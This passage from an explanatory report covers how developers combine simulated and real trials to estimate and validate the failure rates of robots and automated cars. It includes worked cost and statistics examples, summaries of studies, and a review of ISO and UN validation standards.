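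### The cheapest mixture for a 95% success rate

Suppose a robot has to put away glasses. A real demonstration costs $20, a simulated one costs $0.20, and the simulator costs $1,500 to build. Suppose also that the failure rate is 10/N, where N is the effective number of real demonstrations:

N = n_r + min(n_s/25, 3n_r).

Under this formula, 25 simulated demonstrations count as one real one, until the simulated data counts for three times as much as the real data. Beyond that point, more simulation adds nothing. The prices and the formula are invented, but the 25-to-one rate is similar to the rough estimate for planar pushing.

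A 95% success rate requires N = 200:

| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 95% | $4,000 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 95% | $4,000 |
| 50 | 3,750 | 95% | $3,250 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 93.75% | $2,900 |

The third row shows the cheapest way to reach 95%. With 40 real demonstrations, the robot cannot reach 95%, because the simulated data has already reached its limit. Simulating 25 demonstrations costs $5 and replaces one real demonstration that costs $20, so once the developer has paid for the simulator, it makes sense to use as much simulated data as the limit allows.

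If the robot needed only a 90% success rate, 100 real demonstrations would be enough and would cost $2,000. The cheapest mixture would cost $2,375, so the developer should not build the simulator. At these prices, the simulator saves money only when the required success rate is above 92.5%.

### Why the exchange rate may not hold for rare failures

The robot experiments tested common tasks, such as pushing a block or moving a cup, and none measured how often a robot causes serious harm.

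In the budget example, suppose one glass in 2,000 has a crack and will shatter in a normal grip. Fifty real demonstrations have about a 2.5% chance of including a cracked glass. If the simulator has no cracked glasses either, the robot will probably break every one it picks up. These failures would lower its success rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, far too little to notice in 20 or 30 trials. Even 25 million simulated demonstrations would not teach the robot to handle cracked glasses, because none would include one.

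The exchange rate could also be far better than 25 to one. If the simulator models cracks correctly, the developer can simulate 100 cracked glasses for $20. Finding 100 in ordinary work would take about 200,000 real demonstrations and cost $4 million. Each simulated demonstration would then replace 2,000 real ones.

The worst case is a simulator that makes cracked glass stronger than it really is. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, policies learned from real examples how the real block moved, and relied on simulation where real examples were missing. If the data included no real cracked glass, the robot would copy the simulated grip, and nothing in its training would correct the error. Borrowed data could also help or harm the tokamak predictors, depending on which events it contained.

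How developers select simulated data can add to the problem. Wang and colleagues kept only successful simulated runs, as did Sato and colleagues. This makes sense for teaching a robot an ordinary task, but it can remove the near-failures and recoveries that a robot most needs to learn from.

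## Estimating a real failure rate from few real trials

Simulation can also let developers test with fewer real trials. Even common failures take many trials to measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robots, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. Simulated trials are much cheaper, but the simulated failure rate may be wrong. Several research groups therefore use a few real trials to correct the result of many simulated ones.

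### Correcting a simulated rate with paired trials

The developer runs n real trials and repeats each one in simulation under the same conditions, which gives n pairs. The developer then simulates N further trials, with conditions drawn from the same distribution. The estimated real failure rate is

(1/N) Σ f(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

Here yᵢ is 1 if real trial i failed and 0 if it did not, f(xᵢ) is the simulated result under the same conditions, and f(x′ⱼ) is the result of additional simulated trial j. The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the paired real and simulated results.

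Suppose a robot fails in 12 of 100 real trials. In simulation, it fails in 7 of the 100 matching trials and in 8% of 10,000 further ones. The estimated real failure rate is 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%. This is higher than the 12% in the real trials because their conditions were slightly easier than usual, with a simulated failure rate of 7% rather than 8%.

The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is, because the simulator's error enters both terms and cancels. A better simulator makes the estimate more precise. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. An older method, control variates, also multiplies every simulated result by a weight β. The variance of one corrected result, y − βf, is then

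σ_y² − 2βrσ_yσ_f + β²σ_f²,

where σ_y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results and r is the correlation between them. This is smallest at β = rσ_y/σ_f, where it equals (1 − r²)σ_y². With unlimited simulation, the best weight therefore multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r²:

| Correlation r | Remaining variance | 100 pairs are as precise as | Reduction in the margin of error |
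|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 real trials | 13% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 real trials | 56% |

With β fixed at 1, as in the first formula, a poor simulator can make the estimate less precise. If the real and simulated results vary equally and have correlation r, the variance is 2(1 − r) times what it would be without simulation. A correlation of 0.5 leaves the variance unchanged, and a correlation of zero doubles it.

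### A robot arm and 60 objects

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, plus between 700 and about 2,100 additional simulated trials with objects from a public library. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

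| Policy | Average real score | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.25 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | None |

In the last row, the robot nearly always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining differences in outcome. Subtracting the simulated results raised the variance from 0.014 to 0.029. This is discouraging for safety testing, where developers hope for a success rate even closer to 1.

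Going by the formula, pairing could save about half of the real trials in the first row. The actual saving was smaller partly because the team used cautious confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. In tests on artificial data with a known true average, these intervals contained that average at least as often as their stated confidence level. Intervals from a standard control-variate method sometimes contained it less often than stated, and this happened when they were narrowest. That method estimates its own variance from the same few pairs and can underestimate it.

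The guarantee also assumes that the paired and further trials draw their conditions from the same distribution, which is hard to ensure when the extra objects come from a different collection. With four starting positions, the general policy's simulated score averaged 0.82 in the paired trials and 0.77 in the further ones. The formula treats this difference as chance in the choice of real trials and lowers the estimate from 0.83, the average of the real trials, to about 0.78. If the difference arose because the extra objects were harder, the lower estimate is wrong.

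### Real drives through intersections

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used control variates to estimate how close a car came to another vehicle, on average. They rebuilt 138 recorded drives through intersections in a simulator and added 781 simulated drives with no real counterpart. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 drives for the same precision.

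The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot, for which the correlation between real and simulated errors in speed was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues also say that their method estimates averages and may miss safety problems in the extremes. A simulator that starts from a recording can reproduce an ordinary distance between cars quite easily, but predicting which drives end in a crash is much harder.

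### When no real trial has failed

For rare failures, the correlation has a simple meaning. Let p be the real failure rate and q the simulated one. When both are small, the variances of the results are about p and q, and their covariance is about the probability that both trials in a pair fail. Therefore

r² ≈ P(both fail)²/(pq) = recall × precision.

Recall is the share of real failures that also occur in simulation, and precision is the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026) derives this limit in a study of overloaded power lines. A correlation of 0.9 requires, for example, recall and precision of 90% each.

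Even a simulator that good saves only a fixed share of the trials. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, and the simulator would reduce that to about 1.7 billion.

A predictor can also do well in ordinary conditions but be useless for rare events. In Iyanda and Arief's simulations, a demand forecast had a correlation of 0.61 with the load on the line. Used as a control variate for overloads that happened once in 1,000 days, it removed less than 0.2% of the variance. A classifier trained mainly on extreme days removed at least 60%, even for overloads that happened once in a million days. The same kind of classifier, trained on ordinary days instead, removed 34% for one-in-1,000 overloads and nothing for overloads rarer than one in 10,000.

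Nobody can measure recall until a real failure has occurred. Suppose a machine completes 1,000 real trials without failing. In simulation it fails in 2 of the 1,000 matching trials and in 0.1% of a million further ones. The first formula gives a real failure rate of 0.1% − 0.2% = −0.1%, which is impossible. If the developer instead estimates β from the pairs, β is zero because the real results never varied. The estimated failure rate and its apparent margin of error are then both zero, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

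Iyanda and Arief found that their intervals became reliable after about 20 observed failures. With only about two failures, the correction could make the estimate worse. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, observing 20 failures takes about 200,000 trials. Importance sampling can make failures more common in a simulator, but the tester does not control the other drivers on a public road.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because the developer can try the real machine in the situations where the simulated one failed. To measure recall, the developer needs real failures in situations where the simulation went well, and has no list of them.

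### Extrapolating from near misses

One approach is to learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Traffic researchers often measure them by time to collision, the seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, extrapolates the pattern of near misses to zero seconds, which corresponds to a crash, without any crash records.

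The analyst chooses a threshold u, say 1.5 seconds, and records how far below it each near miss falls. Under fairly general conditions, these amounts follow a generalised Pareto distribution when the threshold is extreme enough. The probability that a near miss is a crash is then

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the distribution. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). Suppose a car has 1,000 near misses per million miles, and σ is 0.25 seconds:

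| Shape ξ | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 |

Small changes in the shape ξ greatly change the estimated crash rate. If the true shape is zero and the analyst has to estimate both ξ and σ, 1,000 near misses give the crash rate about as precisely as five or six observed crashes would. A million miles would contain 2.5 crashes on average, so the near misses are worth using, but they are far less informative than a large number of crashes.

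This calculation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events as near misses. That is plausible for a car that brakes a little late in traffic, but less so for one that fails to detect a pedestrian and does not brake at all, because its ordinary near misses may not reveal the problem. The estimate also depends on how near misses are measured. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) notes that most such models cover only conflicts between vehicles and omit kerbs, barriers and lane edges. A Waymo car that entered a closed lane without coming close to another vehicle would not appear in the data for those models.

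Checks against real events are still limited. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted an extreme-value model to data from Waymo's sensors and compared its predictions with observed near misses. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. The error could be larger for crashes, which lie further from most of the data.

### Finding failures with 20 or 30 real runs

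Another approach is to look for real failures where the simulator shows none. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) first mapped the failures of two machines in simulation. They then ran the real machines in varied conditions that had been safe in simulation, and trained a statistical model on both sets of results. After each later run, they retrained the model and picked a new condition that the model rated as safe and that was far from those already tried.

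One machine was a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block, and the other was a small racing car that followed a set path. The team allowed themselves 20 real runs with the arm and 30 with the car, then tested the predictions on 20 new runs of each:

| Machine | Real failures predicted from simulation alone | Real failures predicted with real runs added |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 11% | 89% |
| Racing car | 36% | 100% |

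The simulator left out the limits of the arm's reach and the sideways slip of the car's tyres at speed. Both omissions cause failures across a range of conditions, so a few well-placed runs can reveal them. For the arm, finding the extra failures also brought slightly more false alarms.

These results show that recall can improve a great deal with little real data, but the failures were not rare. The percentages imply that the arm failed in 9 of its 20 test runs and the car in 11. The team also varied only two settings on each machine, such as the car's speed and the width of its path. If a failure occurred once in 10,000 runs, a random sample of 30 runs would have a 0.3% chance of including it. The method is promising for dangers that engineers can provoke by turning up a setting, such as skids, but much less so for those that depend on an unknown combination of circumstances.

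### Reusing tests after a software update

A developer who has spent months finding one version's failures would like to reuse that work on the next version. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) made an early attempt at this in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*. They trained a network to move a simulated pedestrian so that a car would hit it, with a small penalty for unlikely movements. When the car changed, they reused what the network had learned about which movements cause a collision.

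Their method estimates the value of each movement in state s as

Q(s) = w₀(s)Q₀(s) + Σ wᵢ(s)Qᵢ(s).

Qᵢ comes from the search on earlier version i, Q₀ is a new search that starts from nothing, and the weights w depend on the situation. The network can therefore use an old search where it still works and the new one elsewhere.

In one experiment, the car's blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. On some versions, the transferred search matched a fresh one with less than a tenth of the training. Fine-tuning only the last layer of the previous network started well but usually ended with worse results than a fresh search. Transfer was harder between systems that failed in different ways. In a simple grid game, the method needed more training than a fresh search until Corso and Kochenderfer added a learned translation between the old and new situations.

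The shrinking blind spot is a favourable case because it always points in the same direction, so each version's failures resemble the last one's. A real update may also create a new blind spot. If the developer reuses only the old search and finds nothing, the old failures may be gone, but the developer has learned little about new ones. Part of the search should therefore start from scratch after each update.

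*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) later applied failure searches to commercial driving software. The patterns behind known failures also caused collisions in similar scenarios, but the searches could overfit to the training scenarios or keep finding the same kind of failure.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reuses old test results to estimate a new version's average performance, without needing pairs. The team trained a network on 1,000 evaluations of each of five earlier versions of a driving policy to predict the policy's score from the scene and some easily obtained measurements. They then corrected the predictions with 200 evaluations of the sixth version. The estimate's variance was 38.4% lower than with those 200 evaluations alone, making it about as precise as an estimate from 325 evaluations. The test used interactive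 simulation in place of real driving.

Old results cannot bias this estimate, because the correction comes entirely from the new version. But the estimate can miss a rare failure that the update introduces. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 drives, there is an 82% chance that it does not appear in 200 evaluations, and data from the older versions cannot reveal it because they never had it.

### Whether to deploy or keep testing

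A developer can compare the harm expected at the upper confidence bound with the benefit of deployment, and then decide whether more testing is worth its cost. Suppose a delivery robot will make a million trips before its next update. Each trip is worth $3, and a serious failure causes $20,000 of harm. The company has made 10,000 test trips without a failure, and each further test trip costs $20.

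By the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate the robot would cause 300 failures and $6 million of harm, twice the $3 million benefit. The company could make another 20,000 test trips for $400,000:

| Test results | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harm at that bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10,000 trips | 3 in 10,000 | $6 million | Do not deploy yet |
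| No failures in 30,000 trips | 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | Deploy |
| One failure in 30,000 trips | 1.6 in 10,000 | $3.2 million | Do not deploy yet |

Whether to pay for the extra trips depends on how likely they are to finish without a failure. That chance is 82% if the true failure rate is one in 100,000, and 14% if it is one in 10,000. A clean result would allow a deployment worth at least $1 million, even if the failure rate were at the upper bound. On that cautious estimate, the tests are worth $400,000 in the first case but not in the second. The company has to judge which case is more likely, and simulation can help with that even when it cannot tighten the bound.

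If the company had used its best estimate of the failure rate, which was zero, it would have deployed after the first 10,000 trips. Iyanda and Arief compared the two rules in a simulated study of power lines in Surabaya, Indonesia. When planners sized each line's reserve capacity by the best estimate from ordinary simulation, 46% of lines exceeded the permitted outage rate. Using the 95% upper limit instead reduced this to 24%, a larger improvement than the further drop to 15% from adding the learned control variate.

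The bounds in the table assume that the company fixed the number of trips in advance. If it checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as they look good, the bounds will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with confidence intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops, but demonstrates the method only on synthetic examples.

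### What regulators and standards require

The limit on harm can come from how often human drivers cause accidents, rather than from the developer's own accounts. The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that can arise in a car even when no component is faulty. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. Needless braking could cause a rear-end collision, so the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause such collisions. Engineers can add a safety factor and then convert the limit into a distance that test cars have to drive.

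For highly automated cars, the same calculation gives test distances too long to be practical. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways to shorten road testing and found that each had missing steps or other serious weaknesses, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Regulators do accept simulated tests as part of the evidence, provided that the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems ask about five properties:

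- capability, meaning what the simulator can model and where its limits are
- accuracy, meaning how closely it reproduces physical tests
- correctness, meaning whether its data and code are sound
- usability, including the training of the people who run it
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions of use.

The guidelines are not binding, but the EU included the same five properties in its 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires a similar assessment when manufacturers use simulation to validate driver-assistance systems.

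A manufacturer can show that the simulator is accurate by repeating physical tests in it, which gives pairs of real and simulated results like those from the robot experiments. Most of these pairs will come from manoeuvres that engineers can stage safely, so they may not reveal an error like the one in the earlier skid example.
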